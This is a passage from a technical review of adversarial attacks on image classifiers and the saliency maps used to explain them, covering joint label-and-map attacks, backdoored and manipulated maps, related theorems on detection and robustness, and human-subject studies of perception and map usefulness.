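A more direct test of maps comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who built the saliency detector. They asked whether one altered image could get a wrong label and still produce the map of the clean image. Their attack minimises

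$$\ell_{\text{label}}\big(f(x),\, c_t\big) + \lambda\, \big\lVert g(x) - m_t \big\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $f$ is the classifier, $g$ is the map method, $c_t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and $m_t$ is the map the attacker wants. The first term is the usual loss for a targeted attack. The second grows as the map moves away from $m_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. If $m_t$ is the clean "dog" map, the attacker searches for an image that the classifier labels "ostrich" but whose "ostrich" map looks like the "dog" map.

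Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the classifier and the map method, and a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). For each of two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, they drew 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly and assigned each a random wrong label. They tested four kinds of map: plain gradient maps, CAM, MASK and RTS. MASK searches for the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the score. RTS trains a separate network to predict such regions directly.

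An ordinary PGD attack fooled both classifiers every time. The joint attack succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases, with an average confidence of at least 98% in the wrong label. The table shows how much the maps changed on ResNet-50. The distance is the average difference per pixel between the maps of the attacked and clean images, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Map | Joint attack succeeds | Distance, ordinary attack | Distance, joint attack | IoU, ordinary attack | IoU, joint attack |
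|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 | not given | above 0.5 |
| CAM | 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 | not given | above 0.5 |
| MASK | 98% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| RTS | 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

This is strong evidence against relying on a single map. An examiner with the clean original could have seen that an ordinary attack changed the RTS map, but even that comparison would show almost nothing after a joint attack. The MASK result is weaker evidence, since maps with an IoU of 0.65 often still differ visibly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues count a map as plausible if its IoU exceeds 0.5, a threshold they borrowed from object detection.

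The attacker could also choose where the bright area went. When $m_t$ was a random rectangle or circle, the attack still fooled ResNet-50 at least 99% of the time. The resulting CAM maps were at a distance of 0.04 from the chosen shape and 0.50 from the clean map. Gradient maps were harder to control, with a distance of 0.10 from the chosen shape and 0.16 from the clean map. In another experiment, the attack gave an image the label of one class and a map copied from a photograph of a different class.

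Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the joint attack on a competition-winning classifier for skin lesions. The maps of attacked images overlapped those of the clean images with an IoU above 0.62 for all four methods. The attack also worked when it shifted pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness, although MASK resisted this version better.

Hiding the shift in the map did not make attacks harder to detect by other means. One version of feature squeezing, which smooths the image, caught 97.3% of ordinary attacks and about 99% of joint attacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then designed the attack to evade feature squeezing too. Detection by smoothing fell to 16.5% for attacks on MASK and 3.4% for attacks on RTS, while the maps stayed about as close to the clean ones as before. A second detector of a different kind therefore helps against attackers who prepared only for the map, but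 attackers who know about both detectors can design an attack to evade them.

### Comparing several maps, and retraining one

Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain their success by a gap between the classifier and the map, which describes only part of how the classifier reaches its answer. Since each method describes a different part, they expected that an image made to fool one method might not fool another. The table shows the distance from the clean map on ResNet-50 when they checked each altered image with all four methods:

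| Map used to check | Ordinary attack | Image made to fool gradient map | Image made to fool CAM | Image made to fool MASK | Image made to fool RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

An image made to fool the gradient map shifted the CAM and RTS maps about as much as an ordinary attack did, and an image made to fool MASK shifted the RTS map more than three times as much. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the deception transfers poorly between methods. The conclusion is weaker for images made to fool CAM, which shifted the RTS map by 0.13, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary attack.

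An examiner could therefore compute several kinds of map and look for disagreement without needing the clean original. But map methods often disagree on clean images too, so the examiner would need to know how much disagreement is normal. An attacker could also add a term for each map to the objective. Zhang, Wang and colleagues raise both problems but leave them for later work, so their results don't show how hard it would be to fool all four maps at once.

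Their other countermeasure was to retrain RTS, a map method that is itself a trained network. They added joint attacks to its training and rewarded it for giving attacked images different maps from clean ones. Afterwards, the joint attack no longer reproduced the clean map, and the maps of clean images hardly changed. The retrained version also responded more strongly when random noise made the classifier err, which suggests that it followed the classifier more closely.

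This result is encouraging but limited to one method. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM are fixed formulas with no trainable parameters of their own, so the same remedy would require changing the classifier. The defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed their designers' own tests, so someone else would need to test the retrained RTS with an attack designed specifically against it.

### A correct label with a misleading map

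An attacker can also do the reverse, changing the map while leaving the label correct. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered photographs slightly so that the predicted label stayed the same but the map was very different. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, discussed earlier, found the same weakness in CLIP.

The attacker may not need the model's parameters. *eXIAA* (2025) describes an attack that uses only a model's predictions and the maps computed for them. The attack changes the image in a single step, and the paper tests it on a convolutional network and a vision transformer. This setting is much easier for the attacker than the one in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*.

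Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph of a dog could add a perturbation that moves the map's highlight from the dog to a fence, while the classifier still labels the picture "dog". An examiner who treats a misplaced map as a sign of tampering would be right that someone had altered the pixels. But the picture would still show what the camera recorded, and the label would still be correct. Even if a misplaced map were a reliable sign of alteration, it wouldn't tell the examiner whether the alteration had changed the classifier's label or only the map.

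### One pattern for many images

The joint attack above needs a new search for every image. Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, looked for a single pattern that works on many images, including ones the attacker has never seen. They first found that ordinary universal perturbations visibly shifted CAM, Grad-CAM and RTS maps, so the maps might help detect these perturbations.

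Ning and colleagues trained a generator, a network that turns random noise into a perturbation, to change the classifier's label while keeping the map as it was. These aims conflict because the most effective places to change an image tend to be the areas that a map highlights. A universal pattern, which is added unchanged to every image, also has to preserve a different map for each one. They report that their patterns still fooled classifiers at a high rate on three datasets while changing the maps only slightly.

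Reusing one pattern across many images might expose the attack, because an examiner who had those images could remove each picture's content and average what remained to make the pattern visible. But the generator produces a different pattern from each new sample of noise, so an attacker could easily avoid reusing one.

### Models altered so that their maps mislead

A map can also mislead if someone has altered the model. *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (2020) describes networks trained to keep their accuracy but produce a false map whenever an image contains a hidden trigger. The maps look normal on images without the trigger, so checking the model on ordinary photographs wouldn't reveal the problem.

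Other altered models give misleading maps on every image. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) introduces a benchmark of this kind, Salience-Hoax Activation Maps (SHAMs), and proposes a remedy. The weakness arises because a classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its raw scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the gradient of a single score, which Grad-CAM uses.

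The earlier Grad-CAM example shows how this works. For the clean photograph, "dog" scored 2 and "ostrich" scored 1.25. The "dog" map used a weight of 0.5 for the face channel and −0.25 for the grass channel. Suppose someone alters the model so that both scores also include twice the total activation of the grass channel, which is 10. The scores become 22 and 21.25. They still differ by 0.75, so "dog" keeps its probability of 68%. But the grass weight in the "dog" map is now 1.75, and the map changes as follows:

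$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&0.25&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix}2&1&1.75\\1&2.25&3.5\\1.75&3.5&5.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The four brightest cells now form the bottom-right block instead of the top-left one, and the two blocks share only the centre cell. The map has shifted towards the grass, although the photograph and the model's answers are unchanged.

DiffGradCAM computes the map from differences between class scores instead of from one score. In the example, the added term cancels when the "ostrich" weights are subtracted from the "dog" weights, so the result is 0.25 for faces and −0.75 for grass both before and after the alteration, and the map is bright only over the dog each time. Gu and Tresp used a similar subtraction to separate the maps of different classes.

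The cancellation works only for changes that affect every class equally. A perturbation that turns "dog" into "ostrich" has to change the difference between the two classes' scores. An attacker who knew about DiffGradCAM could also use its map as $g$ in the joint objective. If an examiner suspects the model itself, a simpler check is to recompute the map with a copy from a trusted source.

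## Mathematical results: must a changed prediction change the map?

The joint attack described in the last section gave photographs a wrong label while keeping the map for the wrong label close to the clean map. This result is compatible with a theorem that makes such attacks look difficult, because the two compare different maps.

### Why a new label has to change some map

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, proved that, for certain kinds of map, an attack that changes the label must change the true class's map, the wrong class's map, or both. Let $x$ be the clean image, which the model labels $y$, and $x'$ the altered image, which it labels $y'$. Write $f_c$ for the raw score of class $c$ and $I(x, c)$ for the map of that class. Their measure of discrepancy is

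$$D(x, x') = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert I(x,y) - I(x',y)\rVert_1 + \lVert I(x,y') - I(x',y')\rVert_1\Big),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the sizes of the changes over the whole map. The main assumption is completeness, which means that the values in a map add up to the class's score. Under that assumption,

$$D(x, x') \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)\big).$$

The right-hand side is half the margin by which the true class leads on the clean image. It doesn't depend on the perturbation, so an attacker can't get below it by using a bigger budget.

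To change the label, the attacker must lower the score of $y$, raise the score of $y'$, or do both, and these changes must add up to at least the margin. If a map's values sum to the score, they must change in total by at least as much as the score does. Adding the changes for the two classes and halving gives the bound.

In the earlier Grad-CAM example, the clean photograph scored 2 for "dog" and 1.25 for "ostrich", so the bound is 0.375. If we keep the negative values, the perturbation changed the "dog" map by 1 in total and the "ostrich" map by 1.5, which gives a discrepancy of 1.25. (The constant of −6 in the "ostrich" score makes no difference because it is the same before and after.)

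The bound can be fairly close to the discrepancy that attacks cause. On a small CIFAR-10 network, Boopathy and colleagues measured a median discrepancy of 4.36 and a median bound of 3.54. But the bound was at most 0.52 for the 10% of images with the smallest margins, so it guarantees little when the model is already unsure.

Also, some of the most popular maps don't satisfy completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists integrated gradients as complete, but not plain gradient maps or Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM fails partly because it sets negative values to zero. Suppose the example network had a third channel with a weight of −0.25 for "dog" and 0 for "ostrich". An attacker who raised its activation by 4 in the bottom-right cell would lower the "dog" score from 2 to 1 and change the label to "ostrich". That cell's value for "dog" was already negative, so Grad-CAM would show it as zero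 before and after the attack. The "ostrich" map wouldn't change either, because the channel has zero weight for that class.

### What the theorem doesn't cover

Even with complete maps, the bound doesn't apply to the comparison that people usually make, between the maps for the predicted label before and after an attack. Consider an invented image with two cells:

| Map | Clean image | Altered image |
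|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "Ostrich" | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

The label changes from "dog" to "ostrich", and the discrepancy is 1, above the bound of 0.5. But the map for the predicted label is (2, 0) both before and after the change. The joint attack was designed to produce this kind of match.

All four maps in the table are also bright in the same cell. The theorem guarantees a change in how much evidence the maps show for each class, but not in where that evidence lies. The misplaced-map hypothesis requires a change in location, so the theorem doesn't support it.

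Boopathy and colleagues found that their two-class measure was harder to evade than a one-class measure. They searched for attacks that produced a chosen wrong label with as little discrepancy as possible. On CIFAR-10 with CAM maps, a larger perturbation budget changed the two-class discrepancy about a third as much, in relative terms, as the discrepancy for the true class alone. In one example, an attack made the network label a photograph of a monkey "fish" while keeping the "monkey" map steady. This disturbed the "fish" map even more than an ordinary PGD attack did.

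An examiner who has only the suspect image can't calculate this measure, because it requires the clean image and the true label. Boopathy and colleagues also give a version that doesn't need the wrong label in advance. It averages over every class except the true one, weighting each by the model's confidence in it. They designed this version for training, where the clean image and its label are available.

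The examiner could try using a cleaned-up copy of the suspect image in place of the original, as Sun and colleagues did with rebuilt images. If the model labels the copy differently, the theorem applies to the pair, because the proof doesn't require an attacker to have caused the difference. For the same reason, the guaranteed discrepancy isn't evidence of an attack. Any two images with different labels must show it, including an unaltered photograph and a blurred copy that the model misclassifies, and the examiner would already know that the labels differ.

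The theorem has been more useful for defence. Boopathy and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the largest discrepancy an attacker could cause. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the network classified 27.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 17.0% after ordinary adversarial training. Accuracy fell to 6.5% when the penalty covered only the true class's map, which supports using the maps of two classes. However, the adversarial training baseline was weak compared with that of Mądry and colleagues, who trained a larger network and tested it under a shorter attack.

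### Why a map can change when the output doesn't

The reverse can also happen. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered ImageNet photographs so that VGG-16 gave almost the same output while the map came to resemble that of a different photograph. They minimised

$$\lVert h(x') - h_t \rVert^2 + \gamma \lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert^2,$$

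where $h$ is the map, $h_t$ the map they wanted, $g$ the network's output and $\gamma$ the balance between the two aims. They tested six kinds of map, including plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation, on 100 photographs each. The predicted label never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

A network with two inputs shows how this is possible. Let

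$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2).$$

For brightness values of zero or more, the output is the larger of the two inputs. At (0.51, 0.50), the output is 0.51 and the gradient is (1, 0), so a gradient map puts all the importance on the first pixel. At (0.50, 0.51), the output is still 0.51, but the gradient is (0, 1), so all the importance moves to the second pixel. Each pixel has changed by only 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels. The map changes this abruptly because the gradient jumps where the two pixels are equal, even though the output is continuous everywhere.

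The integrated-gradients map can jump even when it satisfies completeness. With a black baseline, it goes from (0.51, 0) to (0, 0.51), and its values add up to the output both times.

Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the effect to curvature. The images that produce a given output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. In the two-pixel network, the surface is a line with a right-angled corner at (0.51, 0.51), where the gradient turns by 90 degrees. Real networks have many such corners.

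Their theorem covers networks that replace each ReLU with a smooth version called softplus:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the closer softplus comes to a ReLU. Let $n(p)$ be the gradient at image $p$, scaled to length 1. If $p$ and a nearby image $p_0$ give the same output, and the gradient's length stays above some positive minimum between them, then

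$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0)\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d(p, p_0).$$

Here $d$ is the distance along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature nearby, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The idea of the proof is that curvature measures how fast the perpendicular direction turns, so the total turn is at most the fastest rate times the distance.

This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that any map has to change. For an actual ReLU network, $\beta$ is infinite, so the bound rules nothing out. The evidence that maps change this much comes from the experiments.

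We can see the effect of $\beta$ by replacing the first ReLU in the two-pixel network with softplus:

| $\beta$ | Map at (0.51, 0.50) | Map at (0.50, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5025, 0.4975 | 0.4975, 0.5025 |
| 100 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 1.00 |

Dombrowski and colleagues therefore suggest computing the map from a smoothed copy of the network, with $\beta$ around 1, without changing the classifier. In their tests, this method recovered the original maps and was substantially harder to manipulate, even when they attacked the smoothed map directly. SmoothGrad worked about as well but typically needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network.

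Smoothing makes the map more stable, but the map then describes the classifier less exactly. At (0.9, 0.1), a small change to the second pixel has no effect on the real two-pixel network, yet the smoothed map with $\beta = 1$ gives that pixel 31% of the importance.

Another remedy is to train the classifier so that its maps are stable. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) did this on MNIST and found that gradient maps became much more robust, with little effect on accuracy.

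*Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises the manipulation results in stronger terms. It states that a tiny perturbation of a ReLU network's input can change plain gradient, gradient-times-input and Grad-CAM maps by an arbitrarily large amount while the prediction barely changes. It cites Dombrowski and colleagues and Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, but gives no proof of its own.

Dombrowski and colleagues support only part of this. They didn't test Grad-CAM, and their theorem gives a maximum change, not a minimum. It also uses maps of length 1, which can never differ by more than 2. They do show that an attacker can steer a map towards an arbitrary target, which may be where the wording came from. The argument about jumps doesn't apply to CAM, because CAM's weights are fixed and the activations change continuously, so the map can change quickly but can't jump.

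A model's answers on genuine images don't determine its maps either. Suppose images have two pixels, which are equal in every genuine image. The functions $x_1$ and $5x_2 - 4x_1$ then give identical answers on all genuine images, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (−4, 5). *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a general theorem of this kind, by which someone can freely choose a function's gradient in the directions perpendicular to a surface of data without changing its values on that surface. As with the altered models in the last section, this involves tampering with the model rather than the image.

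### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, by Florian Tramèr, proves a result about all detectors, including those that use maps. It treats a detector as a classifier that can also reject an image. The detector is robust for a clean image at budget $\epsilon$ if it labels that image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within $\epsilon$. Rejecting the clean image counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything fails.

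The theorem turns any such detector into an ordinary classifier that is robust at half the budget:

1. Run the detector on the suspect image. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search every image within $\epsilon/2$ of the suspect image for one that the detector accepts.
3. Return the label of the accepted image. If there isn't one, return a random label.

Suppose an attacker has changed the image by at most $\epsilon/2$. The clean image then lies inside the search area, and the detector accepts it, so the search will find at least one accepted image. Any image it finds is within $\epsilon/2$ of the suspect image, which is within $\epsilon/2$ of the clean one, so the image found is within $\epsilon$ of the clean one. The detector never mislabels an image it accepts within that distance, so the label is correct. For example, if $\epsilon$ is 8 brightness levels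 and the attacker moves a pixel from 100 to 104, the search covers values from 100 to 108, all within 8 of the original.

Nobody could run this search in full, because with nine possible values for each of a photograph's 150,528 numbers, the number of candidate images has more than 143,000 digits. But the construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and the paper argues that a lack of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked training images, and the difficulty is doing as well on new ones. A claim about a detector at 8/255 should therefore be about as surprising as the same claim about a classifier at 4/255.

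To compare the two, the paper subtracts the detector's false-positive rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For example, a CIFAR-10 detector might catch 99% of all possible attacks at 8/255 and flag 1% of clean images, with a classifier that is 95% accurate. Subtracting 1, 1 and 5 leaves 93%. The best classifier in the paper's comparison was 79% accurate at 4/255, so a claim to have built such a detector would imply a major breakthrough in classification.

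Of the 14 published detectors that the paper examined, 12 had reported results that implied classifiers far better than any then known. One result was equivalent to 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_2$ budget of 2.9, while the best classifier at half that budget reached 30%. Another detector was reported to succeed on MNIST at a budget larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, which would let an attacker replace one digit with another. The result for an attribution-based detector by Jha and colleagues was not suspect in the same way, because it implied only 30% on ImageNet, below the 55% that classifiers had reached at half the budget. The comparison figures date from about 2021, and robust classifiers have improved since, so some of these gaps have probably narrowed.

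The paper also proves the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$, a detector that rejects any image with a differently labelled neighbour within $\epsilon/2$ is robust at $\epsilon$. It accepts fewer clean images because it rejects those near a boundary between classes. Defences with mathematical guarantees closely match this equivalence. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separately designed detector had 37% at 8/255.

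The theorem covers only detectors that work against every attack within the budget, and it doesn't rule them out. The comparison with classifiers therefore treats results against fixed attacks as claims about all attacks. Most tests of map-based detectors would justify a narrower claim, that the detectors catch attacks designed without knowledge of them, and the theorem gives no reason to doubt that claim.

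The proof also doesn't cover patches, because it adds two distances together and patch sizes don't add up that way. If one copy of an image has a small patch in the top left corner and another has one in the bottom right, each is one small patch away from the original, but no small patch covers the difference between them. SentiNet's results therefore don't imply a breakthrough in classification.

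### Robust models have maps that look more like the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, studied why models that resist attack tend to have clearer gradient maps. They define a model's robustness at an image, $\rho(x)$, as the $L_2$ size of the smallest change that alters the label. They define alignment as

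$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla f(x)\rangle|}{\lVert \nabla f(x)\rVert},$$

where $\langle x, \nabla f(x)\rangle$ multiplies the image and its gradient map pixel by pixel and adds up the results. Alignment is high when the map has the same pattern as the image.

For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, robustness and alignment are equal. The score is $\langle x, z\rangle$, where $z$ is the list of weights and also the gradient. The most efficient attack moves directly against the weights and lowers the score by $\lVert z\rVert$ per unit of distance. The score therefore reaches zero after a distance of $|\langle x, z\rangle| / \lVert z\rVert$, which is also the alignment. For an image with pixels (0.6, 0.8), weights of (3, 4) give an alignment of 1, while weights of (4, −2) give 0.18. The first classifier's map matches the image, and an attacker needs a change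 more than five times as large to fool it.

A similar result holds approximately for ReLU networks without constant terms, if the map shows the difference between the predicted class and its closest rival. For networks with constant terms, Etmann and colleagues proved only that robustness is at most the alignment plus an error term, which may be large.

"On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability" trained networks with different degrees of robustness and measured how closely their saliency maps aligned with the input images. On ImageNet, networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment. The same was true on MNIST until alignment levelled off. For individual images, alignment and robustness were closely related on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. The saliency map of a single photograph therefore doesn't show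 how easily an attacker could have changed its label, or whether an attacker did so.

Etmann and colleagues used only one method to make their networks robust. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) used a different method and also obtained cleaner maps that matched CIFAR-10 images better, but its evidence is a set of example pictures. It cautiously describes the general link as holding "at least in some synthetic settings".

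### Where the results conflict

The theorems are consistent with one another. Boopathy and colleagues proved that the label can't change unless complete maps change too, and Dombrowski and colleagues showed that maps can change while the label stays the same. If an examiner had the clean image and complete maps for both classes, and none of the maps had changed, that would rule out a change of label, provided the true class had a clear lead to begin with. Changed maps wouldn't show that the label had changed.

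Zhang, Wang and colleagues concluded from their joint attack that attackers can keep a perturbation from showing in a map, while Boopathy and colleagues concluded that this is difficult under a proper measure. These conclusions conflict, but the results are compatible, because the joint attack matched the map for the predicted label and the theorem compares each class's map before and after the perturbation. An examiner usually has only the altered image and the map for its predicted label, so I think the joint attack is the better guide to what a map can reveal in practice.

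The discrepancy theorem doesn't make detection easy, so it doesn't conflict with Tramèr's reduction. Measuring the discrepancy requires the true label, and anyone who has that label doesn't need a robust classifier. If a method could reliably estimate the discrepancy from the suspect image alone, and it worked against every attack within the budget without flagging many clean images, the reduction would turn it into a robust classifier. Such a method isn't impossible, but a claim to have found one would need the same scrutiny as a claimed breakthrough in classification.

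## Studies with people: what viewers see in altered images and in maps

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that researchers had generally assumed adversarial perturbations don't affect what people see, but that nobody had tested this thoroughly.

### Noticing a change and being influenced by it

A viewer may notice faint speckle on a photograph of a dog and still see a dog, or notice nothing odd and yet lean slightly towards "cat". Most experiments have measured how such changes influence viewers' judgements, but an examiner looking for tampering needs to notice them.

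Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, each followed by a series of random patterns that cut short their view. The participants pressed one of two buttons, such as "dog" or "cat". The researchers chose perturbations that changed each value by 32 brightness levels, four times the usual test limit, knowing that people could notice them. They computed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, after blurring the images roughly as the eye does.

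As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. This changes the image about as much as the original perturbation does, but the pattern no longer lines up with the object. If the alignment made no difference, only about half of the participants should have done worse on the attacked images than on the controls.

| Choice | Participants | Less accurate on attacked than on clean images | Less accurate on attacked than on control images |
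|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or cat | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

They also showed people pictures that fit neither available answer, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" when the only choices were "dog" and "cat". For all three pairs of classes, participants chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time. A perturbation that only degraded the picture wouldn't have favoured one wrong answer over the other.

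*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives an effect size for what is probably the same data, since the numbers of participants match exactly. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on attacked images than on controls (95% confidence interval). Another 50 people made the dog-or-cat choice with no time limit and still got 13.5% of attacked images wrong, compared with 8.9% of controls. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that perturbations this large may simply cover up important parts of the animal.

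They therefore ran three more experiments with budgets of 2 to 16 brightness levels. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a named class. The last column shows how far the share of choices matching the networks' predictions exceeded 50%.

| The two versions | Question | Participants | Excess over 50% (95% interval) |
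|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like and less cat-like for the networks | Which is more like a cat? | 389 | 3–5 points |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same perturbation mirrored | Which is more like a cat? | 396 | 5–7 points |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat" and towards "truck" | Which is more like a cat (or a truck)? | 389 | 5–7 points |

The cat-or-truck experiment is the most convincing because participants' choices depended on which class the question named. If they had just picked the cleaner or the more distorted version, they would have picked the same one for both questions. The result gives some support to the view of Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations carry real information about classes.

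The influence was much weaker on people than on networks. At a budget of 2 levels in that experiment, participants chose the predicted version 52% of the time, while a network that the attack hadn't targeted did so 85.3% of the time. A two-point shift is useless for judging one photograph, because it takes about 2,500 independent judgments for it to exceed two standard errors. Participants also made few mistakes when asked directly what a single attacked image showed, even at 16 levels.

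None of these main experiments had participants judge whether somebody had altered the image. The closest was a control experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, in which the attacked versions looked more distorted than versions with a mirrored perturbation. That comparison needs two versions of the same photograph, and an examiner usually has only one.

### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can work out what a network mistook an image for. They told most of their 1,800 online participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess the answers.

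In the first experiment, the pictures were 48 synthetic patterns that AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects. Participants chose between AlexNet's label and a random one from the same set, and agreed with AlexNet 74% of the time. For most of the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone report how many participants beat chance, not how often they were right:

| Images | Options | Participants above chance | Images above chance |
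|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patterns | AlexNet's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| Synthetic patterns | AlexNet's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| Synthetic patterns | All 48 labels | 88% | 79% |
| Handwritten digits with up to 14% of pixels changed | The other nine digits | 89% | 73% |
| Photographs with a small patch in one corner | The network's label or a random one | 87% | 100% |
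| Rendered 3D objects with an adversarial texture | The network's label or a random one | 83% | 78% |

These percentages can make a weak ability look strong. Someone who is right 55% of the time on a two-way choice counts as above chance, just like someone who is right 95% of the time, and about half of people who only guessed would score above chance by luck.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the conclusion. It found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly across participants and images. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of answers. Once the experiments controlled for the choice of images, the answer options and the attack method, agreement fell to near chance.

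The patch result is probably the most useful for an examiner. Patches sometimes look like miniature versions of the target class, so a person who can see the patch and knows the wrong label may be able to connect the two. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could do this with a faint perturbation spread over every pixel. They point out that some published examples change pixels by less than one brightness level, which a monitor can't display.

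### Judging whether a label is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, came closest to testing maps on attacked images. Each of their 320 lay participants answered 30 scored questions. For each question, they saw a photograph with the label and confidence score from ResNet-34, a convolutional network, and judged whether the label was correct. Each participant had one kind of extra help, or none.

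A third of the images were clean and correctly labelled, a third were clean and mislabelled, and a third were attacked with PGD at a budget of 16/255. Nguyen and colleagues used this larger budget because saving the images as JPEG files undid most weaker attacks. They didn't tell participants which images were attacked.

The extra help was one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM map
- an extremal perturbation map, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the label's score
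- a map from a separate program that outlines the most prominent object and ignores the classifier
- three similar training images from the predicted class

The table gives the percentage of correct judgments. The figures for attacked images are approximate, calculated from the published averages for all images and for clean ones.

| Extra help | ImageNet: clean, label right | Clean, label wrong | Attacked | Dog breeds: clean, label right | Clean, label wrong | Attacked |
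|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 61 | 71 | 75 | 42 | 68 |
| Grad-CAM | 89 | 59 | 70 | 78 | 39 | 65 |
| Extremal perturbation | 87 | 60 | 75 | 79 | 32 | 59 |
| Prominent-object map | 84 | 60 | 72 | 71 | 46 | 67 |
| Similar training images | 89 | 63 | 75 | 80 | 33 | 58 |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference on ImageNet. The three kinds of map didn't differ significantly there, although one contained no information about the classifier. Showing people similar training images worked significantly better than showing them Grad-CAM or the prominent-object map.

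On dog breeds, both maps of the classifier made people more willing to accept its label, whether the label was right or wrong. Participants shown extremal perturbation maps accepted the false label on about 41% of attacked dog photographs, compared with 32% for participants without maps. They also did significantly worse across all the dog photographs. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the maps often highlight a broad part of the dog's body rather than a feature that would identify the breed.

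When Nguyen and colleagues weighted the clean ImageNet results by how often each kind of image occurs in practice, maps raised accuracy from 84.8% to as much as 88.8%. But most labels are right in practice, so a map that makes people more likely to accept the label will raise this average. Such a map would not help an examiner who suspects an attack, because the label is then probably wrong.

Rejecting a label is also different from detecting an attack, because people reject wrong labels on clean images too. Grad-CAM did not help participants tell attacks from these ordinary mistakes, either on ImageNet or on dog breeds. On ImageNet, participants without a map rejected 71% of the labels on attacked images and 61% of the wrong labels on clean ones, a ratio of 1.17. With Grad-CAM the ratio was 1.18. It was higher for dog breeds, about 1.6 with or without Grad-CAM, probably because the classifier's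 ordinary mistakes confuse similar breeds.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM judged 68.0% of images correctly, and the six who used similar training images judged 76.7% correctly. On attacked images, the Grad-CAM group judged 32 of 46 correctly and the other group 47 of 64, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No researcher worked without either aid, so the trial can't show whether Grad-CAM improved or harmed experts' judgments.

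### Convincing maps for wrong predictions

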